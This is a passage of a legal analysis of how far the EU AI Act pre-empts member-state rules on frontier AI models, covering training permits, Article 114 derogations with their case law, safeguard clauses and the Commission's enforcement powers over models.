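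The state's position is weaker when the developer plans to sell the finished model in the EU. Several duties on models cover their training. Notification can fall due before training ends, the documentation has to describe how the developer trained the model, and Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the model's development. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns from a large amount of data. A developer could therefore argue that the EU has already regulated the training of such models and that a national permit adds a condition.

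The government could reply that these duties bind only a company that places a model on the market, whereas its permit would depend on a different event and apply equally to a model that nobody intended to sell. That reply is much more convincing if the permit concerns dangers that arise during training, such as theft of the model or loss of control in the data centre. If the permit authority mainly examined how the public might misuse the finished product, a judge could easily conclude that the permit was a release licence imposed at an earlier stage.

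### A ban on developing superintelligence

The same division applies to a national ban on superintelligence. Whether a member state could ban training such a system would depend on Article 2(8), as with the permit. A ban on releasing it would fall under the harmonised rules on models, because a superintelligent general-purpose model would be a systemic-risk model, and the Act allows those to be released subject to conditions.

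The government might cite the tobacco judgment, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a state could ban a whole category of products, but the tobacco directive had a clause allowing such bans with the Commission's approval. The AI Act has no comparable clause, and its Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits. The EU added its 2026 ban on AI systems that generate abusive sexual images to that list, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. This suggests that new bans on selling AI are for the EU to adopt.

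The legislators limited that new prohibition to marketing and use. Under the amending regulation, it should not prevent companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. The legislators thus kept development separate from sale even for a product they considered abusive. This fits the view that the Act doesn't regulate development, but it could equally show a preference for leaving developers alone.

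A state could not save the part of the ban that concerns release by making the ban a criminal law. Italy prosecuted Ratti but could not apply its stricter labelling rule to his solvents. A general criminal law, such as one against helping anyone build a biological weapon, whether with a model or a textbook, is safer because it is not aimed at AI products. The amending regulation confirms that conduct covered by the new prohibitions may also break other laws, including criminal ones, and that states may prosecute it.

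### Frontier models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a frontier model for commercially important work, such as writing its own software, looking for security flaws or doing AI research, without ever selling the model. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That exception fits a model still being tested much better than one that has been running part of the business for a year.

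The rules on systems cover more here. If a company builds a programming assistant around its unreleased model and its staff in Paris start using it, the company has put an AI system into service for its own use. The exclusion for research before release then no longer applies to that system, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. But the Act reserves its heavy duties on systems mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, so an ordinary programming assistant would not face most of them, however capable its model.

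The duties on models matter more for catastrophic risk, but the legislators were unclear about when these duties start. According to recital 97, they apply once a model is placed on the market, which includes building it into a product that the developer sells. They should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Yet the recital also says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

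An unreleased model might write much of the code for a chatbot the public uses. The developer could say the model is just an internal tool, like a compiler (the program that turns source code into software). A regulator could answer that the model is essential to the service because the developer can no longer maintain the chatbot without it. The wording supports either view, and the answer may change as the developer relies more on the model.

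The more internal use the Act covers, the better the EU's own duties protect the public, but the harder it is for a member state to add its own rules. A cautious government that wants its own reporting rule therefore has to argue that the Act's scope is narrow, even if it would like the AI Office to supervise internal models.

A duty to report models that the company neither sells nor builds into a product is probably the easiest of the six measures to defend, because it requires companies only to provide information and does not stop them from selling anything. However, it would cover only developers that train or use such models in the state's territory, and most member states may have very few of them. The state could extend the duty by refusing market access to any company that would not disclose the models it uses abroad, but disclosure would then be a condition for selling a frontier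 model and would meet the same objections as the licence.

### How far scholars think the displacement goes

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* takes the broadest view of the Act's effect on states, calling the Act a "constitutional oddity" because it displaces more than it regulates. The claim concerns AI systems, and the internal programming assistant illustrates it. If the Act covers the assistant but imposes almost no duties on the company that uses it, a state may have lost its power over the assistant without the public gaining protection.

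Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this danger in the 2021 draft, which left minimal-risk systems to voluntary codes of conduct that member states and the Commission would "encourage". The final Act still relies on voluntary codes for such systems. Their warning applies best to the internal use of frontier models, which the Act can cover without imposing duties on it.

In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Gill-Pedro (2025) accepts that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers of high-risk systems and leaves states very little room to add to them. But he finds minimum harmonisation for some "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how certain high-risk systems may affect fundamental rights before they use them. A hospital or immigration office may do more than Article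 27 requires, carry out an assessment when it doesn't have to, or decide not to use AI at all.

Gill-Pedro's reasoning draws on *Keck*, a 1993 judgment about a French ban on reselling goods at a loss. The Court of Justice held that national rules on how goods are sold, rather than on the goods themselves, usually fall outside the ban on trade restrictions if they affect domestic and imported products equally. Gill-Pedro compares a public body's refusal to use an AI system to a rule of this kind, because the provider may still sell the system to other customers throughout the EU. He also notes that the Act's aim of promoting AI belongs to industrial policy, where the EU may support the states but not harmonise their laws. States therefore keep their own priorities about how much AI to adopt.

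This seems convincing for a single authority's decision, but less so if a parliament orders every public body to reject models that have not passed a national test. A developer could argue that such an order is a product requirement enforced through public purchasing. Gill-Pedro also does not cover general-purpose models, because the Act's chapter on them places no duties on deployers, but his argument can be cautiously extended to them. If a ministry may refuse a high-risk system to protect fundamental rights, it can hardly be obliged to use a frontier model that it considers unsafe. Its refusal would protect the ministry's own work but do little to stop a terrorist from using the same model at home.

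There is also a serious case that the AI Act displaces national rules broadly. Gill-Pedro himself writes that EU law now "occupies the field" on AI safety. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the EU now uses Article 114 to build a "common regulated market" that includes protection of the public, and no longer just to remove obstacles to trade. If so, the level of safety in the AI Act is part of a bargain among the member states and the Parliament, and a state that adds its own licence upsets that bargain as well as hindering trade.

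Data protection authorities diverge even when they apply the same regulation, which strengthens this case. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in 2025, Italy's authority moved to ban it under the GDPR while others opened investigations. Separate national laws on frontier models would probably diverge more. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study based on interviews, found that companies valued the Act's single framework because it gave them a level playing field across member states. Companies have an interest in facing one regulator, so their approval shows that uniform rules help them comply, but not how strict those rules should be.

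If the Act displaces national rules broadly, everyone also depends on the AI Office. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union called on the Commission to give the office adequate money and technical means, including enough permanent staff with in-depth expertise. With those resources, a single supervisor with access to every frontier developer is probably better placed than 27 small ones, but without them, the states have given up their power over released models to a supervisor that can't use it well.

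The broad and narrow views lead to much the same answer on a release licence but differ on training and internal use, which are at the edges of the Act's scope.

### The six draft measures under the Act

The table covers only the AI Act. Where the Act leaves a matter open, a national rule would still have to pass the free-movement test.

| Draft measure | Does the Act cover the matter? | Reason |
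|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Covers it | Article 1(2) harmonises the placing of models on the market, and the Act sets duties for frontier developers without requiring approval. |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders | Probably covers it, if testing is a condition of release | Article 55 already regulates evaluation but leaves some choice about who carries it out. As a condition of training, the measure stands or falls with the training permit. |
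| Permit for large training runs | Leaves it open | Article 2(8) excludes development before release. The state's case is weaker for models meant for the EU market, because some of the Act's duties reach back into their training. |
| Reporting of internal models | Leaves it open for purely internal models; probably covers models essential to a product or service | The duties on models begin with placing on the market, but recital 97 is unclear about internal models on which a product or service depends. |
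| Power of immediate suspension | Covers it | Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on models, and the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn. |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Leaves development open; covers release | Article 2(8) excludes development, while the Act allows companies to release systemic-risk models if they meet its conditions. |

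## Asking the Commission for permission to be stricter

A member state can still apply a stricter rule on a matter that the AI Act covers if the Commission agrees. Article 114 lets the state ask for a derogation, which is permission to keep or introduce such a rule. The state doesn't have to argue that the EU's rule is unlawful or incomplete. Its chances of approval depend heavily on whether its own rule is older than the EU's.

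### Old rules and new rules

Article 114(4) of the consolidated treaty (European Union, 2020) covers a state that wants to "maintain" a rule it already had when the EU harmonised the matter. The state can rely on any of the major needs in Article 36, which lists legitimate reasons for restricting trade, including public security and human health and life. It can also rely on protection of the environment or the working environment, meaning the conditions in which people work.

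Article 114(5) covers a state that wants to introduce a rule after the EU has acted, and it is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence relating to the protection of the environment or the working environment. It must also have a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU adopted its measure. Public security and human health as such are not grounds for a request.

In *Land Oberoesterreich v Commission* (2005), a case about genetically modified crops, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) explained the difference between keeping an existing national rule and introducing a new one. EU legislators know about existing national rules when they negotiate, so a state may fairly ask to keep one that the others did not want to adopt. They can't take account of a rule that doesn't exist yet, so a new rule is more likely to undermine what they agreed.

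That reasoning works for food, which member states regulated long before the EU did, but it works poorly for a new technology, because the EU may legislate before any member state has had a reason to, as it did with frontier models.

The state has to prove its case under both paragraphs. The Commission must then verify, under Article 114(6), that the rule is not arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1225* (2024), on Danish meat products, the Commission interpreted the last condition as excluding only rules whose effect on the market is disproportionate to their aim. A literal reading would rule out every request, since any stricter rule hinders trade a little.

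### Six months, and approval by silence

The state has to notify the Commission of its rule and the reasons for it, and it can't apply the rule while it waits for a decision. Two cases from the 1990s established that this is true even of a rule that has been in force for years.

Germany had restricted pentachlorophenol (PCP), a toxic wood preservative, in 1989, and wanted to keep its rule after the EU adopted a laxer one in 1991. The Commission approved this, but France sued. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the approval because the Commission had barely explained it. The Commission approved the German rule again later that year, with fuller reasons. The judgment still matters because the Court stated that harmonisation would be ineffective if states could apply stricter rules unilaterally, a point the Court of First Instance repeated in 2005.

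A member state could wait a long time for the Commission's answer. *Kortas* (1999) concerned a shopkeeper whom Swedish prosecutors had charged with selling sweets that contained the red colouring E 124. An EU directive allowed the colouring, but Sweden had asked the Commission in 1995 for permission to keep its ban. Sweden was still waiting for an answer when a Swedish court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The judges held that, despite the delay, the shopkeeper could rely on the directive until the Commission approved the ban.

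At the time, the treaty set no deadline for the Commission. Since May 1999 the Commission has had six months to decide, and a national rule counts as approved if the Commission misses the deadline. It may extend the period by up to six months, but only if the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health. A state warning about engineered pandemics could reasonably object to any extension.

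In April 2007 Poland notified the Commission of a draft law restricting genetically modified crops. The Commission adopted a refusal that October, just within its six-month deadline, but Poland didn't receive it until December. In 2010 the General Court annulled the refusal, in case T-69/08, because a decision has to reach the state before the deadline. The draft therefore counted as approved, and no judge had to decide whether it met the conditions for a new rule.

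A state can't count on the Commission missing its deadline, though the Commission sometimes decides at the last moment. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 May 2008* (2008), it answered a Danish request exactly six months after receiving it.

The quick procedure also has a drawback for the state, which has no right to comment before the Commission decides. In the crops case, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess Austria's evidence, and Austria complained that it never had a chance to rebut the result. The judges rejected the complaint because the treaty's drafters wanted a speedy decision. A state should therefore put its whole case in the notification.

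### Danish limits on nitrites

On 26 October 1999 the Commission refused to let Germany and Denmark apply national rules stricter than EU rules they had voted against. Both governments challenged the refusals in court. Germany lost its case over a new rule on insulation, while Denmark, which wanted to keep its old limits on food preservatives, won in part.

*Commission Decision of 26 October 1999* (1999) rejected Denmark's request for stricter limits on sulphites, nitrites and nitrates. Sulphites preserve wine, jam and dried fruit, but can cause severe allergic reactions in people with asthma. Nitrites in cured meat stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, a life-threatening form of food poisoning, but can also form compounds that cause cancer, so both too little and too much can be dangerous. The Commission considered the Danish limits disproportionate.

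Denmark did not rely on new evidence or on a problem that other states lacked, and the judges held that it needed neither, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003). Because assessments of health risks are uncertain, a state that wants to keep an existing rule may judge a risk to be greater than the EU legislators did. It must still prove that its rule protects health better than the EU's and goes no further than necessary.

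Denmark was free in principle to disagree with the EU's legislators, but it won only where the EU's own scientists had given it support. It lost on sulphites because the EU limits seemed sufficient in light of a 1994 opinion by the EU's scientific committee on food. It won on nitrites because the same committee had questioned the EU's maximum amounts in 1995, and the Commission had not taken enough account of that.

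In 2008 the Commission approved Denmark's nitrite limits for two years, and it then renewed the approval several times. By 2024 Denmark had decades of results, and the Commission accepted its figures showing no botulism from meat products since 1980. Meat imports had not suffered noticeably since 1994, and all 302 samples taken between 2020 and 2022 met the Danish limits. No other member state commented on Denmark's request.

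The EU's limits have meanwhile moved closer to Denmark's. Denmark allows at most 60 milligrams of added nitrites per kilogram in most meat products. The EU's general limit for meat products was 150 until October 2025, when it fell to the equivalent of 120. Article 114(7) requires the Commission to consider changing the EU rule whenever it grants a derogation. But the Commission attributed this change to a new EFSA assessment and a wide consultation, so it isn't clear how much the Danish example contributed.

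A derogation protects a national rule only while it is stricter than the EU's. For some preserved meats, the new EU limit is stricter than Denmark's, so the Commission let Denmark keep its own limit only until the EU limit took effect. Denmark may keep its other limits until the EU's are equally low.

Proving that a rule is stricter can be hard. Germany wanted to keep its older limits on several metals in toys after the EU adopted new ones in 2009. Germany limited how much of a metal a child's body could absorb in a day, while the EU limited how much could escape from the toy. In 2015, in case C-360/14 P, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's refusal for antimony, arsenic and mercury, because Germany had not proved that its limits gave better protection.

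### Insulation, crops and diesel cars

In the German insulation case, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court 21 January 2003* (2003), Germany had asked the Commission for permission to apply stricter rules than the EU's to mineral wool, whose fibres the EU had classified as a possible cause of cancer. The parties also disagreed about which version of the treaty applied, because the explicit conditions for new national rules had only just taken effect. The judges upheld the Commission's refusal and treated the conditions as cumulative, meaning that a request must meet all of them.

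In 2003, for example, Austria notified the Commission of a draft law from the province of Upper Austria that would have banned genetically modified seeds and animals for three years. Austria relied on a report about farming without such organisms, and stressed the province's many small farms and the importance of organic agriculture. The European Food Safety Authority found no new evidence that could justify a ban, and no sign that the province had unusual ecosystems. The Commission added that small farms exist in every member state.

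At the hearing, the judges asked how large the problem was. The province could not say whether anyone had even recorded genetically modified organisms there. It was acting out of fear that they would arrive once an informal EU moratorium on new approvals ended. The Court of First Instance considered this too general and upheld the refusal. It also dismissed an argument based on the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities may act against a serious risk before science has settled how large it is. Austria had failed the conditions of Article 114(5), so the Commission had no choice but to refuse. The European Court of Justice (2007) dismissed the appeal. (The EU later gave states a separate opt-out for growing such crops.)

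In 2005 the Netherlands asked to limit soot from new diesel cars to 5 milligrams per kilometre from 2007; the EU limit at the time was 25. In practice, new cars would have needed a filter. The Commission soon proposed the same limit for the whole EU, but only from 2009. The Dutch government pointed to the country's dense population and heavy traffic close to homes. It also said that so much pollution came from abroad that national standards could influence only 15% of the average concentration.

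The Commission refused, and the Court of First Instance upheld the refusal in *Netherlands v Commission* (2007). It held that a state can't use Article 114(5) against "a general environmental danger", meaning one that arises in broadly comparable terms throughout the member states and therefore lends itself to a common solution. The problem must be specific to the state but doesn't have to be unique to it, because local features can turn a general danger into a specific problem. But the judges didn't find the Dutch problem specific, partly because the Netherlands was one of five states where pollution had exceeded the limits in every area in 2004. They held that the share of pollution from abroad didn't make it specific either, since a small country almost inevitably receives much of its pollution from its neighbours.

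The Dutch government won on appeal, for a different reason. The Commission had written that it had no official Dutch data for 2004, although it had registered the Dutch report almost three months before its decision. The CJEU annulled the refusal in *Kingdom of the Netherlands v Commission of the European Communities* (2008) because the Commission has to examine all relevant evidence and explain its conclusions. The judges did not examine the lower court's definition of "specific". The ruling came in November 2008, and the EU's own limit would apply to new types of car within ten months.

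### What the successful requests had in common

| National rule | Old or new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German restriction on PCP | Old | Approved twice, because the first approval lacked adequate reasons |
| Swedish ban on colouring E 124 | Old | Sweden could not apply the ban while it waited for an answer |
| Danish limits on nitrites | Old | Refused in 1999, but approved repeatedly since 2008 |
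| Danish limits on sulphites | Old | Refused, and the Court upheld the refusal |
| German limits on antimony, arsenic and mercury in toys | Old | Refused, and the Court upheld the refusal |
| German rules on mineral wool | New | Refused, and the Court upheld the refusal |
| Upper Austrian ban on genetically modified organisms | New | Refused, and the courts upheld the refusal |
| Dutch limit on diesel soot | New | Refused, but the Court annulled the refusal because the Commission ignored data |
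| Polish restrictions on genetically modified crops | New | Approved because the refusal arrived late |

Most of these requests ended in court, so they can't give a reliable success rate, but they do show a fairly clear difference between old and new rules. A state defending an old rule can win an argument about how dangerous something is. None of the four new rules succeeded on its merits, and the two governments that won in court did so because the Commission had made a mistake. An annulment isn't permission, since the Commission may re-examine the request and refuse it with better reasons.

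### Could a frontier licence count as an old rule?

A licensing requirement for frontier models would easily fit the grounds in Article 114(4). Preventing a biological attack protects both human health and public security, and a state could argue that the EU legislators had underestimated the risk, as Denmark did with nitrites. But Article 114(4) covers only national rules that already existed when the EU adopted the harmonising measure. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and no member state appears to have required a licence for frontier models before then.

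A state might try to present its licence as the continuation of an older law, such as one that requires permits for dangerous installations. The Danish case gives this argument a little support, because the European Commission treated the order it examined in 2024 as an existing rule even though the order dated from May 2023, long after the EU's 2008 regulation on food additives. But Denmark had limited nitrites in meat all along and had only reissued the text. The argument would be much weaker for a permit law that nobody had ever applied to AI models.

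The July 2026 amendment may give states another basis for asking permission. Article 114(4) applies after the adoption of "a harmonisation measure", which includes an amending regulation. A state could therefore argue that any national rule already in force in July 2026 is an existing rule in relation to the amendment, because the legislators could have known about the rule when they negotiated the amendment.

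This argument has some force for matters that the EU first harmonised in 2026. For example, if a state already had a stricter ban on apps that create fake nude images than the EU's new one, it could plausibly ask to keep it. The argument is much weaker for frontier models, because the amendment mainly concerned their supervision and a national licence already conflicted with the 2024 text. If a state had introduced such a licence in 2025, it would have needed permission under Article 114(5) at that time. It could hardly qualify for the easier route by going without that permission until the EU next amended the Act.

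The imagined member state has only a draft licence, so its rule would be new in relation to both texts. The amendment might make its position slightly worse, because if July 2026 counts as the date of the EU measure, the state's evidence and its problem would both have to date from after then. June 2024 seems the better date for duties that the amendment left unchanged, but a careful government would also include evidence from after July 2026.

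### Testing the licence as a new rule

**New scientific evidence** is probably the easiest condition to meet. Developers have released far more capable models since June 2024, and the state could submit tests of what these models can do. The Commission would have to consider all the available data, as it should have done with the Dutch report. It could consult outside experts, perhaps the scientific panel that, according to *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights*, supports the AI Office. But the Commission would still make the decision, and because it also supervises frontier models, the state would be asking it to agree that the rules it enforces are too weak.

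A new national rule must protect the environment or the working environment. Protecting human health doesn't justify one, although many of the accidents feared from frontier AI would primarily harm people. If a state raises a specific public health problem, Article 114(8) only obliges the Commission to examine whether to propose EU measures.

Health and environmental problems overlap, though. Soot matters largely because people breathe it in, yet nobody in the Dutch case doubted that air quality was an environmental matter. A state could argue that a pathogen that spreads through air or water is an environmental problem too, especially if it also infects wild animals. A cyberattack that made a chemical plant leak into a river would more easily count as one. The argument would be harder to make for an attack on hospital computers or a model that copies itself to other servers.

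The Court of Justice has interpreted "working environment" fairly broadly, to cover all working conditions that affect health and safety, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions. But that judgment concerned social policy, where the European Union treaty refers to improving the working environment "to protect workers' health and safety". The term could cover technicians in a data centre, or laboratory staff who follow a model's instructions. A licence that protects the whole population from a released model goes far beyond those workers.

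**A problem specific to the state.** A worldwide risk can be specific to one state, but only if local conditions make it a different problem there. The same chatbot gives the same answers in Lisbon and Helsinki, and a pandemic that began in either city would threaten both. Under the test in the diesel case, such a danger is almost by definition general. Pointing out that most frontier models come from abroad and that the state has no control over how they are built wouldn't help either, because most member states could say the same, just as many of them receive soot from their neighbours.

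Some states differ from the rest. One might host most of the EU's large training runs, and so be more exposed than others to the theft of a model or a loss of control during training. That would give it a stronger case for a derogation to require a permit for training than to require a licence for release. But the Act probably leaves training to the states, so the state probably wouldn't need a derogation to require the permit.

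**The problem must have arisen after the EU measure.** The Commission could reply that the legislators already considered these dangers in 2024, because recital 110 describes biological, cyber and control risks. They also defined systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition adjusts as capabilities advance. In the diesel case, the Court of First Instance said that Article 114(5) is meant in particular for new phenomena that the EU could not take into account when drafting its rules.

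The state's best answer is that an imagined danger is different from an existing one. Legislators may know that models could one day help amateurs make a pathogen, but not when that might happen or how well their rules would work. But the more the state relies on a disaster that hasn't happened, the more its case resembles Upper Austria's. A licence is a precaution, and the judges in that case didn't consider the precautionary principle relevant once one of the conditions was not met.

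**Proportionality.** Denmark could show that its limits barely affected imports, but a refused licence would keep a model and every product built on it out of the country. The state would have to explain why it needed such a drastic power when the AI Office can already have a model restricted or withdrawn. It should also expect suspicion if the first licence went to a domestic AI company.

The other draft measures that the Act displaces would face the same conditions. The waiting time is a further problem for the power of immediate suspension, because the state could not use that power at all until the Commission gave its approval. For emergencies, the treaty provides a different instrument in Article 114(10), a safeguard clause like the one in *Ratti*.

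### The best argument for a member state

A government would do best to build its request around a local vulnerability. In the Netherlands, for example, much of the land lies below sea level and the country depends on pumps and storm barriers. Tests after July 2026 might show that a new generation of models could find and exploit flaws in the software that controls those pumps and barriers. A successful attack could flood large areas with salt water and industrial waste, which is plainly environmental damage. Cyberattacks would be a danger everywhere, but few other states would face this risk of flooding.

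The request would be stronger still if the EU were already negotiating its own licensing system. The Dutch government could then ask for a few years' head start instead of a permanent exception, which would make the licence look less like a rejection of the common rules. In the diesel case, the Court of First Instance accepted that a state may apply a planned EU rule early, provided that waiting would cause particular problems on its territory, and recognised that some local problems can't wait for the EU to negotiate new rules.

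The weakest point is the link between the local problem and the licence. Only the pumps and barriers are particular to the Netherlands. A model that could sabotage them could probably also attack a German power grid or a French hospital, so a licence for the whole model would mostly address the general danger that Article 114(5) excludes. The Commission could also answer that the Netherlands should secure its barriers first, which would be cheaper and would protect it against attackers using the model from abroad. The Commission would very probably refuse to allow the licence, and a court would probably uphold the refusal if the Commission had read all the evidence and answered on time.

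## Emergency measures against a dangerous product or model

The Commission can take six months to answer a request for a derogation, and the state has to wait. That is too slow when a product is already hurting people. Many EU product laws therefore contain a safeguard clause, which lets a national authority restrict a dangerous product first and justify the restriction afterwards.

Article 114(10) of the treaty requires EU legislators to include a safeguard clause in harmonisation laws "in appropriate cases". National measures under such a clause must be provisional, serve a non-economic aim listed in Article 36, and undergo EU review. Unlike with Article 114(4) or (5), a state can't rely on Article 114(10) alone and needs a safeguard clause in the EU law that covers the product.

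The details differ from law to law, but the procedure usually has four steps:

1. A national authority finds that a product endangers people, even though it may carry a CE mark.
2. The authority provisionally restricts the product in its own country.
3. The state notifies the Commission and the other member states and gives its evidence.
4. The EU, usually through the Commission, decides whether the restriction is justified. If it is, the EU can extend it to every member state. If it isn't, the state has to lift it.

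A safeguard measure is supposed to end with the same rule for all member states, whereas a derogation can leave one state with a stricter rule for decades, as with the Danish limits on nitrites.

### Insulation, implants, sutures and maize

A French ban on cellulose insulation containing ammonium salts went through all four steps. French manufacturers of this insulation, which is mostly recycled paper, had begun to use the salts as a flame retardant in place of boron compounds. In damp conditions the salts can give off ammonia, which irritates the eyes and lungs, and residents complained. The chemicals regulation REACH did not restrict this use. In the summer of 2013 France banned the insulation and notified the Commission under Article 129 of REACH, which lets a state act against a substance that complies with REACH if the state has good grounds for believing that urgent action is essential.

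The Commission had 60 days to decide, and it approved the ban in October 2013. Under Article 129, France then had three months to start the procedure for an EU-wide restriction, which a state must do to keep an emergency ban on a substance. The EU adopted its restriction in June 2016. It was milder than the French ban because it allows insulation to contain the salts if the insulation releases very little ammonia in a standard test. The restriction took effect in most member states in July 2018, so people there waited about five years longer for protection than people in France.

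The best-known national action on medical devices also came from France. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. For years PIP had secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors visited the factory in March 2010, and the national agency suspended the sale and use of the implants by the end of the month. The British regulator warned clinics within days.

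A power to suspend a product is of little use until somebody discovers the danger. The French agency acted quickly once it knew about the PIP implants, and its action helped patients in other countries. But several hundred thousand women worldwide had already received the implants by then, even though the factory was in France.

The Court of Justice's *Medipac* judgment (2007) limits who may act against a product that carries the CE mark. A public hospital in Crete had invited bids to supply surgical sutures. It rejected the CE-marked sutures offered by a company called Medipac because the hospital's surgeons considered them unsatisfactory. The Court held that the hospital could not reject the sutures on safety grounds by itself. It had to suspend the purchase and inform the national authority for medical devices, which could start the safeguard procedure. If the hospital urgently needed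 sutures in the meantime, it could obtain others, but it would have to prove the urgency and keep its response proportionate.

*Medipac* slightly weakens the argument that public bodies may refuse AI systems they distrust. A hospital can decide not to buy an AI system at all, but if it invites bids for a high-risk system, it may be unable to reject a CE-marked one merely because its own doctors think it is dangerous.

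*Fidenato* (2017) concerned the evidence a state needs to justify emergency measures. In 2013, Italy asked the Commission to adopt such measures against MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised, and submitted new studies by Italian research institutes. The Commission concluded that Italy had not shown a need for urgent action, so Italy imposed its own ban on growing the maize. The European Food Safety Authority later found nothing in the studies that justified emergency measures. Prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who had grown the maize despite the ban, and the Italian court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

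Under EU food law, a state may adopt interim emergency measures if it has first informed the Commission and the Commission has not acted. It may keep them until the EU decides. The Court of Justice confirmed this power in *Fidenato*, a case about genetically modified maize, but held that the state must show that the product is evidently likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. The precautionary principle can't replace that condition, partly because genetically modified crops must pass a full scientific assessment before anyone may sell them.

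That reason doesn't apply to frontier models, which need no approval before release. A government could fairly argue that it should need less evidence to suspend a model that no public authority has assessed than to ban a type of maize that the EU has authorised. But it can make this argument only if a clause in the AI Act allows it to intervene.

### The AI Act's safeguard clause for AI systems

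The AI Act contains a safeguard clause, in Articles 79 to 81, but it covers AI systems and not models. According to the European Commission's page *Article 79*, the procedure starts when a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority then checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, up to 15 working days. The authority may itself restrict the system only if the company fails to take adequate action in that time.

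The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of any restriction. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission must decide whether the restriction is justified within six months of the notification. If it approves the restriction, every member state must take appropriate measures against the system. If it disapproves, the state that imposed the restriction must lift it. For practices that the Act prohibits, the periods are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

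A recital reproduced by Springlex limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. This is narrower than the clause's opening words suggest. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision) would often fall outside all three categories, even if someone had used it to attack a hospital. Article 80 does let an authority act when a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk.

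Article 82 goes further by letting an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. For example, a tool that sorts emergency calls might meet every requirement and still give dangerously low priority to patients with an unusual accent. The authority must require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews the decision. Article 82 resembles Article 129 of REACH.

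Article 82 covers almost nothing yet because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, national authorities can use the safeguard procedure mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. These rarely involve the biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks that worry the hypothetical member state.

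### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

A national authority usually can't start the procedure for the products that most people associate with frontier AI. Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, only the AI Office supervises systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model, such as OpenAI's chatbot and Anthropic's coding agent. The AI Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever built the model.

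There are four main exceptions. A national authority remains responsible for a developer's own system if it:

- relates to a product that falls under certain other EU safety laws, such as a medical device or a toy
- is a high-risk system for critical infrastructure, such as a safety component in a water or electricity network
- comes from a police force or border authority, or from a bank or other financial institution that uses it in connection with its financial services
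- is a high-risk system for the administration of justice.

National authorities also keep supervising most organisations that merely use a system. If a Spanish insurer uses an American developer's chatbot, the Spanish authorities supervise the insurer and the AI Office supervises the developer.

The exception for infrastructure looks the most useful against catastrophic risk, but whether it applies depends on what the system is for. The Dutch authority would supervise a system that a developer sold to run the safety controls of Dutch storm barriers, but not the same developer's general chatbot, even if an attacker could use the chatbot to sabotage the barriers.

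A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions allegedly broken and give good reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers, or why it won't. There is no deadline for finishing an investigation. A state that considers a chatbot dangerous but can't point to a breach has no right to an answer under this procedure.

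The AI Office has stronger powers than most national authorities could use effectively against a foreign developer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists powers to enter a company's premises in the EU, seal its records and question its staff. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. It must notify the national authority before taking a system off that country's market, but it doesn't need the authority's consent.

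### The Commission's powers over models

A different set of provisions, Articles 88 to 93, applies to models themselves. The powers, which the Commission has had since 2 August 2026, become more intrusive step by step:

1. The Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance (Article 91).
2. After consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
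3. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The detailed rules on access, experts and fine proceedings took effect on 10 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces them in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

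Article 93 is less clear about how quickly the Commission can act. The Commission may require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat that condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission could arguably skip the evaluation in an emergency. A provider would probably reply that restricting or withdrawing a model must require at least as much evidence as ordering mitigation. The provider would also have the right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The chapter has no separate procedure for interim orders, and if a provider refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission's main means of pressure is a fine.

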